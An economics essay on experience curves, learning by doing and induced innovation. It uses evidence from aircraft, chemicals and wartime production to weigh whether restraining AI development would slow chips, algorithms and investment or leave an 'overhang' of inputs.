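# Learning by doing, experience curves and induced innovation: does restraining a technology also slow the inputs it depends on?

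## The overhang objection and the reply that inputs depend on use

Technologies get better and cheaper for several reasons. People get better at making a thing as they make more of it, which economists call learning by doing. An experience curve shows this by plotting unit cost against the number of units produced so far. Firms also direct their research toward saving scarce inputs and improving products that sell, which economists call induced innovation. But some improvement comes from basic science or other industries, and would happen whether or not anybody bought the technology. Economists have long asked how much each source contributes. The answer now matters for artificial intelligence because it affects what would happen if governments or companies restrained AI for a time and then lifted the restraints.

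Restraint here means any rule or agreement that limits AI training, research or use, or the supply of chips. A pause is a temporary full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for slower progress without a halt. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wanted a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Both kinds of proposal face the objection that progress afterwards would be faster and more dangerous than without any restraint.

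### The objection

Suppose governments forbid training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, above a certain size for five years. Meanwhile, engineers keep designing faster chips, factories keep making them, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation. When the ban ends, developers can use all of this at once, and AI makes years of progress in a few months. An overhang is the gap a restraint opens between what developers have built and what they could quickly build with the inputs available. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute, the computing power that goes into a training run. An overhang of two orders of magnitude then means that developers could quickly train on a hundred times as much compute if the rules allowed it. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*,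 discusses a different gap, the "capability overhang" between what models can do and what people yet use them for, which a slowdown would shrink.

A sudden advance could be worse than a steady one even if both end in the same place. The LessWrong post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* illustrates this objection, though it rejects it. In its example, AI capabilities rise from 0 to 10 over ten steps. In one world they gain a point at each step, and in another they stay at 0 for nine steps and gain all ten points in the last. Safety researchers have time to study systems at 7, 8 and 9 only in the first world. Stein-Perlman adds that this time is most valuable near the end, when models are powerful and it is clearer what a dangerous one looks like. Governments and auditors also adapt more easily to smooth progress.

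The worry is common even among people who take the dangers of AI seriously. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, favors building the means to restrain AI but lists overhangs as one way restraint could do harm. Algorithms can pile up as well as chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines a proposed international deal under which companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and a consortium would decide which were too dangerous to implement. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned techniques almost at once, and a growing number of countries and companies would have enough computing power to try. The piece forecasts that AI-driven AI progress would run 25 times faster if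 the deal failed in 2033.

AI progress draws on five inputs: better chips, the stock of chips, better algorithms, money, and skilled people. The stock of chips is growing very fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) points out that a proposal to slow AI only works if it cuts at least one input or makes developers use their inputs less efficiently. The overhang objection assumes that the other inputs keep growing during the slowdown.

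### Catching up or resuming

Stein-Perlman describes two simplified models of what happens when a leading developer stops doing larger training runs for a while and then starts again. In the catch-up model, the developer jumps after the pause to the point on an underlying progress curve that it would have reached anyway, which implies a full overhang. In the resumption model, progress continues at the old rate from where it stopped, so a three-year pause delays all later progress by three years and there is no overhang. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between but says he does not know where.

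It would help to know how good a model somebody could have trained in 2018 with as much computing power as OpenAI used for GPT-4, its 2023 model. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, then computing power accounts for most of the progress, and a developer with enough money and chips could catch up quickly. If it would have been much weaker, a good deal of the progress between 2018 and 2023 came from algorithms and know-how, and catching up depends on whether those keep improving during a pause.

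Either way, an overhang matters only if the restraint ends abruptly or developers find a way around it. If a ceiling on training holds permanently, what developers could have built without it makes no difference. If the ceiling rises gradually, developers can use up the overhang slowly. The overhang becomes a problem when the ceiling lapses on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government drops it in alarm at a foreign rival. Historical cases might show how often technologies have advanced suddenly after a restraint ended this way, but Stein-Perlman doubts that close parallels exist. A discussion under *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* offers the US navy between the world wars as a possible case.

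The catch-up model treats the rise of the underlying curve as exogenous progress, which would come with time even if nobody produced or used the technology. Progress is endogenous when producing, selling or using the technology causes it. Stein-Perlman argues against a full catch-up because a lot of AI progress is endogenous.

The simplest reason is experience. Stein-Perlman argues that a developer would do better at a training run of 10^28 operations if it had done one of 10^27 operations a year earlier. AI progress also feeds back into its own inputs. AI tools may speed up AI research. Sales revenue pays for larger runs and gives firms a reason to attempt them, and the promise of better models attracts investment before the revenue arrives. A developer that is making progress can hire and keep researchers more easily, and exciting systems attract more people to the field. Conversations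 between users and chatbots supply data. Progress can also slow itself, because a frightening new ability may turn companies or governments against further work. Without quantifying any of these effects, he judges that the loops speed progress up on balance, so a pause that interrupts them makes a full catch-up even less realistic.

The loop is easy to see for at least one input, money. In November 2026 a stock market crash wiped out about $3 trillion in value. A popular explanation was that investors feared new AI regulation after the US midterm elections. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, blame disappointing revenue instead. They cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and take in only $3.6 trillion in related revenue over the same period. On both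 accounts, investors were responding to what they expected AI to earn. A restraint that lowered expected sales would presumably drive some of them away too.

### The reply and its first counter

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023 and published later, uses the same idea to reply directly to the overhang objection. It names three things that drive AI progress: hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure. Infrastructure here ranges from software tools for very large training runs to having enough very smart people in one place working on the same problem. If developers paused large training runs, demand for nearly all of these would fall. Firms would invest less in chip design and in expanding production, and would make fewer chips. Research would get less money, and fewer people would enter the field. The objection requires the inputs to keep advancing quickly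 while AI is paused, but on this view they would slow down too.

The author also argues that many steps towards a more capable system depend on the step before, so a developer with plenty of chips and money may still need nearly as long to work through an overhang as the same progress would have taken without a pause. The author adds that objectors who think researchers must learn from ever more powerful models tend to expect the decisive period to be short anyway, perhaps a couple of years. For a pause to shorten that period much, developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most.

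Construction schedules give this some support. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives about two years for a major upgrade of a chip factory and two to five years for its examples of data centers drawing more than a gigawatt. But lead times slow a rebound only where companies still have to build. Data centers built during the restraint to serve customers would be ready as soon as it ended.

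The author similarly concedes that a sharp jump after a pause would be much less surprising if the pause held back a single input while everything else continued at the same speed. Commenters on the post argued that a realistic pause would be much like that. One pointed out that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is also a video game company, and that games had paid for the hardware before AI did. People would also still need chips to run existing models. The commenter therefore expected chips to improve much as before, and forecast that the largest training run could jump 32,000-fold after a three-year pause.

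The point about games is now much weaker. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion, or 93%, of the $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue that Nvidia reported in November 2026, according to Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*. If that data center revenue vanished, sales to gamers could not fund research on the present scale. But a ban on large training runs would not eliminate it, because data centers also answer customers' requests, and this part of the counterargument has grown stronger. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Chips that developers no longer needed for training would be put to other uses. It is much less certain how long that demand would keep growing if the models stopped improving.

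The author thought the chip shortage at the time of the post showed that manufacturers expand cautiously in a boom and would be more cautious still if their largest customers cut back. The commenter answered that there may be physical limits on how fast anyone can build, and that a near-monopolist has an interest in keeping supply short. If physical limits are the constraint, a modest fall in demand would change output very little. Another commenter argued that existing commitments would keep chip research going for a few years, and that newcomers would lose interest in the field only after a pause had lasted five years or more and the world expected it to continue. If so, a short pause might end before the inputs had slowed much.

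### How much of the progress is endogenous

Most of this disagreement is about what share of each input's improvement is endogenous, meaning that it comes from the production, sale or use of AI. Suppose an input grows at a rate g when nothing restrains AI, a share s of this growth is endogenous, and a restraint removes a fraction r of the AI activity behind that share. During the restraint, the input grows at the rate g × (1 − s × r).

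An input that would have improved tenfold over the period still does so if s is zero, and the whole gain is available when the restraint ends, as in the catch-up model. If s and r are both one, the input does not improve at all, and progress resumes where it left off. If s is one half, a restraint that stopped all use would leave a gain of about 3.2-fold, and a restraint that stopped half of it would leave 5.6-fold. This simplified calculation assumes that exogenous and endogenous progress add together without affecting each other, and that a restraint takes effect immediately.

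A commenter on the AI Impacts blog wrote that computing power "will keep getting cheaper regardless of whether we pause frontier AI", which puts s for chips close to zero. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes the opposite about algorithms. In its model, new algorithmic ideas come from experiment compute, the computing power that developers use for research trials, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. Both could be right, in which case a pause in AI research would build up a large overhang in chips and a small one in algorithms.

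The fraction r needs as much care as s, because "use" can mean training runs, research spending, sales to customers, or chip production. Training runs give developers practice at working on a large scale. Research spending pays for the experiments and the people behind new algorithms. Sales bring in revenue and user data. A rule can stop one of these and leave the rest alone. Stein-Perlman notes that if developers learn mainly from training, a rule that only stops them from releasing models still lets them learn how to make more powerful ones, though they would lose the revenue from releases.

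A restraint can even reduce one use of an input while increasing another. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that devotes 64% of its computing power to making its models more capable and 19% to serving customers. Their proposed change would cut the first share to 19% and raise the second to 51%. Research to improve models would fall by more than two-thirds, but the company would need as many chips as before.

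Rules on AI developers affect chip production less directly than other kinds of use. Engineers at a chip factory gain experience from every chip they make, whether it is used to train a model, run one for customers or render a video game. A limit on training affects that experience only if it leads manufacturers to make fewer chips.

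## How production experience lowers cost: learning by doing and Wright's law

The best evidence that production experience lowers cost comes from aircraft factories. In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of the cost of an airplane against its place in the production sequence. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, the mass production of cars and the dream of a family airplane apparently inspired the work. Costs fell steeply over the first few airplanes and then more and more slowly. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes, the curves looked like straight lines.

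A straight line on those axes means that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time experience, the total number of units produced so far, doubles. This is Wright's law:

c = c0 · Z^(−b)

Here c is the cost of the latest unit, c0 is the cost of the first one, Z is experience, and b measures how quickly cost falls. Doubling Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), however large Z already is. The learning rate, or percentage fall per doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.32 as a typical value of b, which makes the learning rate about 20%. The 200th unit then costs 80% as much as the 100th, the 400th costs 64% as much, and the 800th about 51%. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* notes that Wright's own hypothesis concerned the average labor cost of all the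 airplanes built so far. Over long production runs, his version and this one give nearly the same learning rate.

Each doubling of cumulative output takes as many units as the firm has already made, so a firm with steady output learns more and more slowly. For the same reason, under Wright's law, halving a firm's output reduces its improvement by less than half. Suppose a firm has made 1,000 units, makes another 1,000 every year, and has a b of 0.32. Its unit cost falls by 36% over the next three years. If a rule halves its annual output, its unit cost still falls by 25% over that period.

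Solar panels are a well-known modern case. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* reports that their price fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while cumulative capacity doubled nearly 21 times. It puts the learning rate at about 20%, in line with the average of published studies, although the two end points alone imply nearly 24%. Most technologies, including bicycles, fridges and coal power plants, have not fallen exponentially in price as firms made more of them.

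Wright explained the pattern by arguing that workers become more proficient, design changes interrupt them less often, set-up time is spread over more airplanes, and better tooling lets the firm use less skilled labor. Mishina points out that Adam Smith gave almost the same list in 1776 to explain the productivity of a pin factory. But Smith was explaining the benefits of scale, meaning the number of pins a factory makes per day, rather than the number it has ever made. The two usually rise together, so they are hard to separate statistically. Wright may not have cared which he was measuring. One of his data series had fewer than 150 airplanes and the other fewer than 40, over several years, so a monthly rate of output would have meant little.

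### Arrow's step from the factory to the economy

In the 1950s economists concluded that the accumulation of machinery explained only part of how much richer countries had become, and that technological progress had to account for the rest. Robert Solow and others treated this progress as simply rising with time. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, compares this treatment to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, first published in 1962, Kenneth Arrow (1971) called trend projections "a confession of ignorance" and complained that they are not policy variables. If knowledge grows simply with time, governments cannot speed it up or slow it down.

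Arrow made knowledge depend on experience instead, and measured experience by cumulative investment, roughly all the machinery an economy has ever built. He drew partly on Wright's evidence that labor hours per airframe seemed to fall with the cube root of the number built, which is a learning rate of about 21%. He also cited the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per man-hour rose by close to 2% a year over 15 years without new investment. From studies of learning, Arrow concluded that people learn by solving new problems and not by repeating old ones. His examples are a little hard to reconcile with this premise, because the ironworks and the airframe plants seemed to improve by making more of the same thing. Counting investment rather than output fits the premise better, since new machines bring new problems.

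Groth (2016), in *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing*, gives a simple version of the model. The level of technology is K^λ, where K is the capital stock and λ, a number below one, measures how strongly the economy learns from investment. In the long run, output per worker grows at λn/(1 − λ), where n is the growth rate of the labor force. If λ is one third and the labor force grows by 1% a year, output per worker grows by 0.5% a year.

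All progress in this model is endogenous, so a policy that discourages investment also slows the growth of knowledge, though not permanently. Long-run growth does not depend on saving behavior, so a lasting cut in investment eventually leaves the economy growing at its old rate but poorer than it would have been. After a temporary cut, the economy grows unusually fast for a while because capital is scarce and new investment earns high returns. Even an economy that learns only by doing therefore catches up somewhat, though it has to build the missing machines first.

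In Arrow's model, learning is an unintended by-product of investment, and it spreads quickly from the firm that invests to all the others. Groth notes that the investing firm therefore gets only part of the benefit, which gives governments a possible reason to intervene. Because learning spreads between firms, a restraint on a few large ones would also slow learning in firms that the rule does not cover.

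### Inside the plant

Neither Wright's curve nor Arrow's model shows who learns or what they learn. Mishina investigated what lay behind the learning curve at Boeing's main plant in Seattle, using the US Army Air Forces' detailed records of the B-17 program. The plant built nearly all of Boeing's 6,981 B-17 bombers. The five airplanes delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labor each, but by August 1944 an airplane took 15,316 hours. Over the whole program, labor hours per airplane fell by about 28% with each doubling of output. However, the curve deviated systematically from the data during 1944, and Mishina suspects that it leaves something out.

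New equipment, earlier experience and a simpler design do not explain Boeing's productivity gains well. Boeing had most of its buildings and tools in place by May 1942 and later produced as many as 362 airplanes a month with equipment planned for 75. It had little earlier experience, since it had built only about 2,100 airplanes in the previous quarter-century, most of them smaller and not made of metal. The B-17 did not become simpler either, as Boeing made over 1,500 engineering changes to the mass-produced versions, many of them to add armament.

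The workers did not become more skilled either. Many of the craftsmen who had built the early B-17s enlisted or became supervisors, and Boeing had to lower its hiring standards to replace them. It employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944. These women had held factory jobs for only a year or two when the plant reached its best performance.

Mishina credits the production system, the way work moved through the plant. An airplane spent an average of 1.48 months there in late 1942 and 0.48 months in 1944. The superintendent of tooling thought that more interchangeable parts had helped a great deal by reducing rework during assembly, which took about 80% of the labor. Workers also made 12,493 suggestions in 1944, and Boeing used 2,380 of them. But turnover was so high that the workers themselves can hardly have held most of the plant's knowledge.

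Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, came to a similar view using detailed data from a major car maker's assembly plant. They studied how the plant acquired knowledge, how people passed it on and where it ended up, and how learning at hundreds of processes along the line added up to the plant's overall productivity. Workers were an important channel for learning, but they did not retain most of the knowledge. Levitt and colleagues think this fits with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For example, if a day-shift worker reports that a door keeps going on crooked and an engineer adjusts the fixture that holds it, the night shift can fit the door correctly without having learned anything.

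Ordinary spending also explains some of what looks like learning. When firms launch a product, they train staff, assign extra engineers and get new equipment running. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) pointed out that this early spending raises productivity for a long time afterwards. They nevertheless thought that the many real-world examples, and an even larger number of experiments, left a strong impression that learning by doing matters a lot.

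### Why learning rates differ

Learning rates also varied in wartime production. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) reports that a doubling of output cut the labor needed for several types of ship by 16 to 22% on average, and the labor needed for an airframe by about a third. Groth cites rates from 12 to 24% even for a single design, the Liberty cargo ship.

McNerney and colleagues trace part of the variation to the product's design, using a model in which engineers improve things by trial and error. In the simplest case, the product has one component, whose cost c is between 0 and 1. At each attempt, an engineer creates a new version with a random cost in that range and keeps it if it is cheaper. The chance that it is cheaper equals c, and a cheaper version costs on average half as much as the old one, so the expected saving per attempt is c × c/2. As the component gets cheaper,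 improvements become both rarer and smaller. After many attempts, its cost is proportional to one divided by the number of attempts, so doubling the number of attempts halves the cost.

In most products, a change to one part affects others. If a factory replaces a forklift with a conveyor belt, it may have to rearrange the steps before and after. In the model, each change therefore alters the costs of d components at once, and the engineer keeps it only if their total cost falls. Halving the cost halves the chance that the next attempt will succeed when d is one, but cuts it to an eighth when d is three, because three random costs have to come out low together.

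The result is Wright's law with b = 1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of any single component. The learning rate is 50% when γd is 1, about 20% when γd is 3, and 11% when γd is 6. Real products typically have a learning rate close to 20%. The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate.

In real designs, some components are harder to improve than others. Over time, the component that improves most slowly comes to make up most of the total cost and determines how fast that cost falls. Cost may then stay flat for a long time and drop suddenly when somebody improves that component. If several components are equally hard to improve, their separate drops average out and total cost falls more smoothly.

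The engineers in this model choose at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better. They proposed testing the model by comparing how interdependent the parts of real products are with how fast those products have become cheaper. This test is difficult because nobody has a good way to measure γ on its own.

### What "experience" stands for

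The model of McNerney and colleagues counts attempts at improvement rather than units produced. It gives Wright's law in its usual form only if attempts rise in proportion to production. McNerney and colleagues describe cumulative production as a proxy for innovative effort, and list investment, installed capacity, research spending and even time as alternatives. A single learning rate can therefore combine many causes. Our World in Data attributes the falling price of solar panels to larger factories, research, cheaper raw materials, operating experience, competition and cheaper capital, among other things.

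History gives some reason to doubt that production alone is enough to improve technology. People have always produced goods, but Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, points to long periods when technology did not improve. For millennia Europeans used a horse harness that choked the animal, until the Avars brought a much better one in the sixth century. Young's explanation is that people can learn only a limited amount from working with any one process. They learn quickly when the process is new, then more slowly as they approach its physical limits, until somebody invents a new process.

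Inventions in turn depend on production, because most start out worse than what they eventually replace. Even after James Watt's improvement of 1765, people mainly used the steam engine to pump water out of mines. In 1869, waterwheels and turbines still supplied 48.2% of the primary power in American manufacturing.

In Young's model, invention and learning limit each other, and the size of the market determines which one limits growth. In a small market nobody invents anything, and faster learning makes no difference. In a very large market, invention is so profitable that it outpaces experience, and research subsidies do nothing for long-run growth. A cut in production would slow progress in such a market even if research budgets stayed the same. In markets between these sizes, both invention and learning affect growth. Solow's *Learning from ‘Learning by Doing’* (1997) also combines gradual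 improvement through learning with discrete innovations, but treats the innovations as a separate process. If Solow is closer to the truth, restraining production could stop the gradual improvements while the discrete innovations continued.

Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, estimated learning curves for 221 specialty chemicals made by one large American firm. They used detailed cost and research records and accounts from staff to explain why some curves were steeper than others. Costs fell most reliably with production for products on which the firm had run specific projects, especially research into the manufacturing process. In general, production experience had neither prompted nor informed this research.

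Cumulative output was still correlated with lower costs, which Sinclair and colleagues explain by the firm's incentives. The firm expected products that had sold well to keep selling well, so research into making them more cheaply promised the largest return. A project that saves a dollar per kilogram is worth $10,000 a year if the product sells 10,000 kilograms a year, and $1 million if it sells a million. The firm therefore directed its research money toward the products it expected to sell most. Sinclair and colleagues suggest that the strong link between cost and experience in other industries may reflect such incentives as much as learning.

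This finding doesn't refute the claim that restraint slows the inputs to AI, but the claim has to rest on expected sales as well as on practice. Learning on the factory floor stops when production stops, whatever firms expect, while research aimed at future sales depends on how long firms think the restraint will last. If a chip maker expected a pause to end within a year, a cheaper manufacturing process would be worth almost as much to it as before, so it would probably keep paying for the research. Its chips would then improve during the pause and add to the overhang. If it expected the restraint to be permanent, it might cut the research at once, or even before the rule took effect.

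The chemicals study covers only one company, and Boeing's bombers became cheaper to build largely because the plant found better ways to run its production line, so neither mechanism is likely to explain the whole effect of production on cost. But if much of that effect comes from the incentive to do research, the reply is weakest for short pauses.

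## Separating the effect of experience from the passage of time

An experience curve can fit the data closely even if production has done nothing to lower cost. Suppose a product gets 10% cheaper every year for reasons unrelated to its own production, while its cumulative production happens to double every two years. Cost then falls by 19% with each doubling, which is an ordinary learning rate. Halting production would not slow the fall in cost, but the experience curve would look the same as if the fall depended entirely on production.

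Sahal first pointed this out in 1979. Let cost fall exponentially with time, c = c0 · e^(−mt), and let experience grow exponentially, Z = Z0 · e^(gt), where m and g are the two yearly rates. Solving the second equation for t and putting the answer into the first gives

c = c0 · (Z/Z0)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with b = m/g. The derivation assumes no connection between production and cost, so a good fit to Wright's law is not by itself evidence of one.

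### Two laws that usually agree

Researchers who study technological change use "Moore's law" to describe any technology whose cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared it with Wright's law and four other rules, using 10 to 39 years of cost and production figures for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer.

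Production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology, although many of the data series were short and some were very noisy. Nagy and colleagues estimated b for each technology both from its experience curve and by dividing the yearly rate of cost decline by the yearly growth rate of cumulative production. The two estimates nearly matched, as Sahal's algebra implies.

Nagy and colleagues tested each rule by fitting it to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. But Wright's law gives the cost at a given level of cumulative production, so a real forecaster would have to predict production too. A rule based only on each year's output did worse over short horizons, which they took as a sign of a learning effect in addition to economies of scale.

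A rule that included both time and experience would be more useful here, since its two coefficients would show how much each contributes. Nagy and colleagues tried such a rule but dropped it because its forecast errors were large and erratic, even though it fitted past data well. This pattern is typical of a model that has fitted noise in the data. When time and experience rise together, many different ways of dividing the effect between them fit past data about equally well.

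Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out how large the forecast errors should be. For a Moore's law forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes in cost, the expected squared error is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of the random yearly shocks to cost. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in estimating the trend. For Wright's law, the second term shrinks by a factor of r²/(r² + v), where r is the average growth rate of experience and v is the variance of that growth rate. (This assumes that experience grows as fast on average after the forecast as before it.)

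Wright's law, which predicts cost from experience, and Moore's law, which predicts it from time, are equally accurate if experience grows perfectly steadily. If its growth varies a lot, comparing fast and slow years shows how cost responds to experience. When the standard deviation of experience's growth rate is as large as its average, the typical error of a forecast five years ahead, based on five past changes, is about 13% smaller with Wright's law. The 51 products that Lafond and colleagues studied mostly lacked such variation, because cumulative production is a running total that smooths out booms and slumps in output.

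Lafond and colleagues conclude that Moore's law is more convenient, and just as good, for predicting what will happen if things go on as usual. Predicting the effect of a policy that changes production requires Wright's law, and works only if experience causes the fall in cost. A restraint on AI is a policy of this kind. The technologies in the database of Nagy and colleagues rarely had a large drop in annual output, so we can infer little from the good record of experience curves about what would happen in a pause.

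### How demand exaggerates learning

The effect of experience is also hard to isolate because people usually buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. A fall in cost therefore raises production, and with it experience, even if experience does nothing to lower cost. *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (Nordhaus 2009) uses a small model to show how this affects the measured learning rate.

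In the model, cost falls at a rate a with the passage of time, plus b times the growth rate of experience. Demand grows at a rate d of its own accord, and by another ε percent for every 1% fall in price. Economists call ε the price elasticity of demand. Price equals cost, firms make whatever buyers want, and output and experience grow at the same steady rate g. If cost falls at a rate p, then

p = a + b·g

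g = d + ε·p

Solving these two equations gives

p = (a + bd)/(1 − bε)

g = (aε + d)/(1 − bε)

An economist who plots cost against experience on logarithmic axes, and ignores time, measures a slope of −p/g, which is

−(a + bd)/(aε + d)

The economist would take this to be −b, but it equals −b only if a is zero.

For a product with a = 0.04, b = 0.1, d = 0.05 and ε = 1, output grows by 10% and cost falls by 5% a year. Time accounts for four percentage points of the cost decline and experience for one. The measured exponent is 0.045/0.09, or 0.5, so a true learning rate of 7% looks like 29%. The endogenous share s is one fifth, but the economist would estimate it as one and so predict that halting production would stop progress completely. In fact, cost would keep falling by 4% a year.

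The measured exponent exceeds the true one by a(1 − bε)/(aε + d), which is positive as long as bε is below one. In the extreme case where experience has no effect (b = 0) and demand does not grow by itself (d = 0), the measured exponent is 1/ε. If the price elasticity of demand ε is 3, the apparent learning rate is 21%, the same figure Arrow took from Wright's study of airplanes, even though the curve reflects only how buyers respond to lower prices.

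Nordhaus gives milder examples. If exogenous progress is 1% a year, demand grows by 4% a year and the elasticity is one, a true exponent of zero is estimated as 0.2, and a true exponent of 0.25 is estimated as 0.4.

Adding a time trend to the regression should separate the two effects, but in practice it often makes the results useless. For US nonfarm business from 1948 to 2007, Nordhaus estimated an exponent of 0.28 without a time trend and 2.15 with one. An exponent of 2.15 would mean that every doubling of cumulative output cut costs by 77%. When he estimated 34 industries separately without a time trend, only four had exponents between 0 and 0.5, the range he considers plausible. The industry estimates with and without a time trend were almost uncorrelated.

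Nordhaus was worried about climate models, which often choose between energy technologies according to their future costs. He calculated that if a modeler uses an exponent of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5%, but progress is really exogenous, the modeler will understate the full cost of producing another unit by 39 to 51%. Someone who used a learning rate from the literature to predict how much a restraint would slow AI's inputs could make the same mistake.

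However, Nordhaus treats every source of lower cost other than experience as exogenous, including firms' own research and economies of scale. Both depend partly on how much firms sell or expect to sell. A restraint could therefore slow some of the progress that his model attributes to the exogenous term a, so correcting for the bias he describes does not give the full effect of demand either.

### American war production as a natural experiment

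To separate the effect of experience from that of time, researchers need a case in which something other than price determined demand and output did not simply grow exponentially. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in American arms production during the Second World War. They cite a 2012 simulation by the economist Peter Thompson that shows why ordinary data can mislead. Thompson made cost depend only on time and on random shocks that persisted for a while, but the usual regression still found a nonexistent effect of experience as long as buyers responded to price.

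In September 1939 the US Army had 189,839 men. By the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 it had more than 1.4 million, and defense spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. Military needs drove this expansion, and orders kept changing as strategy changed. In 1940 the government had 12 criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942 it had three: speed of delivery, saving the best factories for the most difficult products, and choosing firms that needed the least extra machinery.

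Output then leveled off and fell as the war went on, which seldom happens with ordinary commercial products. Ford began making its M-20 armored car in May 1943 and was making 400 a month by September. Its output dropped sharply by the spring of 1944 and never returned to the peak. But labor hours per car kept falling more or less continuously, and followed a nearly straight line when the researchers plotted them against experience on logarithmic axes. If the hours had depended on the current rate of output, they should have risen again when output fell.

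Lafond and colleagues compiled three datasets. The first contains 152 monthly series of labor hours per unit, of which 124 are for aircraft, 5 for ships and 23 for Ford products, mostly vehicles. The second covers 523 products of all kinds, with monthly output but only two cost figures for each, one from early in the war and one from late. The costs came from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third consists of ten monthly price indices for War Department contracts from January 1942 to August 1945. Some of these indices combine others.

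The main regression relates the change in cost to the growth of experience:

change in log cost = −a − b × (change in log experience)

Here a is how much cost would fall in a month when experience did not grow. Dividing a by the average monthly fall in cost gives the share of the fall associated with the passage of time. In the labor data, hours per unit fell by about 6.6% in an average month, while experience grew by about 20%. The estimate of b was 0.217, so experience accounted for about 4.4 percentage points of the monthly fall. The other 2.2 points, or a third of the fall, were associated with the passage of time.

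The table shows the results for all three datasets, with the learning rates calculated from the exponents in the 2020 working paper. The contract figures cover seven of the ten indices.

| Data | Learning rate if time is ignored | Learning rate with time included | Share of cost decline that came with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours (152 series) | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs (523 products) | 7% | 4% | 60% |
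| Contract prices (7 indices) | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Ignoring time nearly doubles the estimated learning rate in the second and third datasets. This is the bias that Nordhaus described, although the estimates here are far more stable than his. In the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that experience and exogenous progress both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions". Monthly output made almost no difference once they allowed for both, so economies of scale probably explain little of the decline.

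Results varied a great deal between products. The Quartermaster Corps bought clothing and other common goods that American firms had long produced in large quantities, and the prices it paid rose during the war. The researchers left it out of the combined estimate for contract prices. For medical and chemical supplies, the apparent effect of experience changed sign when they added a time trend. They therefore advise governments to check whether a product's cost has fallen as experience grew before buying more of it to make it cheaper.

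### How firm the split is

The finding that both causes mattered is more reliable than the exact shares. In the *Online Appendix* to the published version (2021), Lafond and colleagues repeated the analysis in many ways. When they let each series have its own time trend, the exponent in the labor data barely changed, from 0.217 to 0.210. The evidence from contract prices is weak, because the effect of experience vanished in the same test, with a margin of error wide enough to include the original estimate.

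Even in the labor data, the split between experience and time depends on how the researchers set up the regression. When they used the previous month's experience instead of the current month's, the exponent fell by half, and time accounted for more than half of the decline. When they allowed for random shocks that persist from month to month, the time trend reversed, and hours per unit would have risen slightly without experience. They accept that drawing conclusions about specific values is "delicate".

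They also had to estimate how much experience manufacturers had before the war, because cost under Wright's law depends on the percentage growth of experience. American firms had made 62,401 aircraft before the war and made 296,429 during it. They had already made about twice as many trucks as they would produce in wartime, but the whole world had built only 22 radars before 1940. For many other products the researchers made rough guesses. Their conclusion would hold if their estimates of the earlier experience behind the contract prices were off by a factor of two, but if the true figures were 20 times lower, time would explain the entire decline in those prices.

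Another difficulty is that the government did pay some attention to efficiency. A firm that performed well could expect further orders, and when two kinds of aircraft could do the same job, the cheaper one may have had an advantage. Lafond and colleagues argue that the scale of the war effort limited this effect, because the government needed nearly every factory it could get. Contracts also gave firms little reason to cut costs, since the government later renegotiated prices to cover actual costs plus a "fair profit", usually of 5 to 13%. The profit motive that drove research at the chemicals firm studied by Sinclair and colleagues was therefore weaker in wartime production, yet costs still fell as experience grew.

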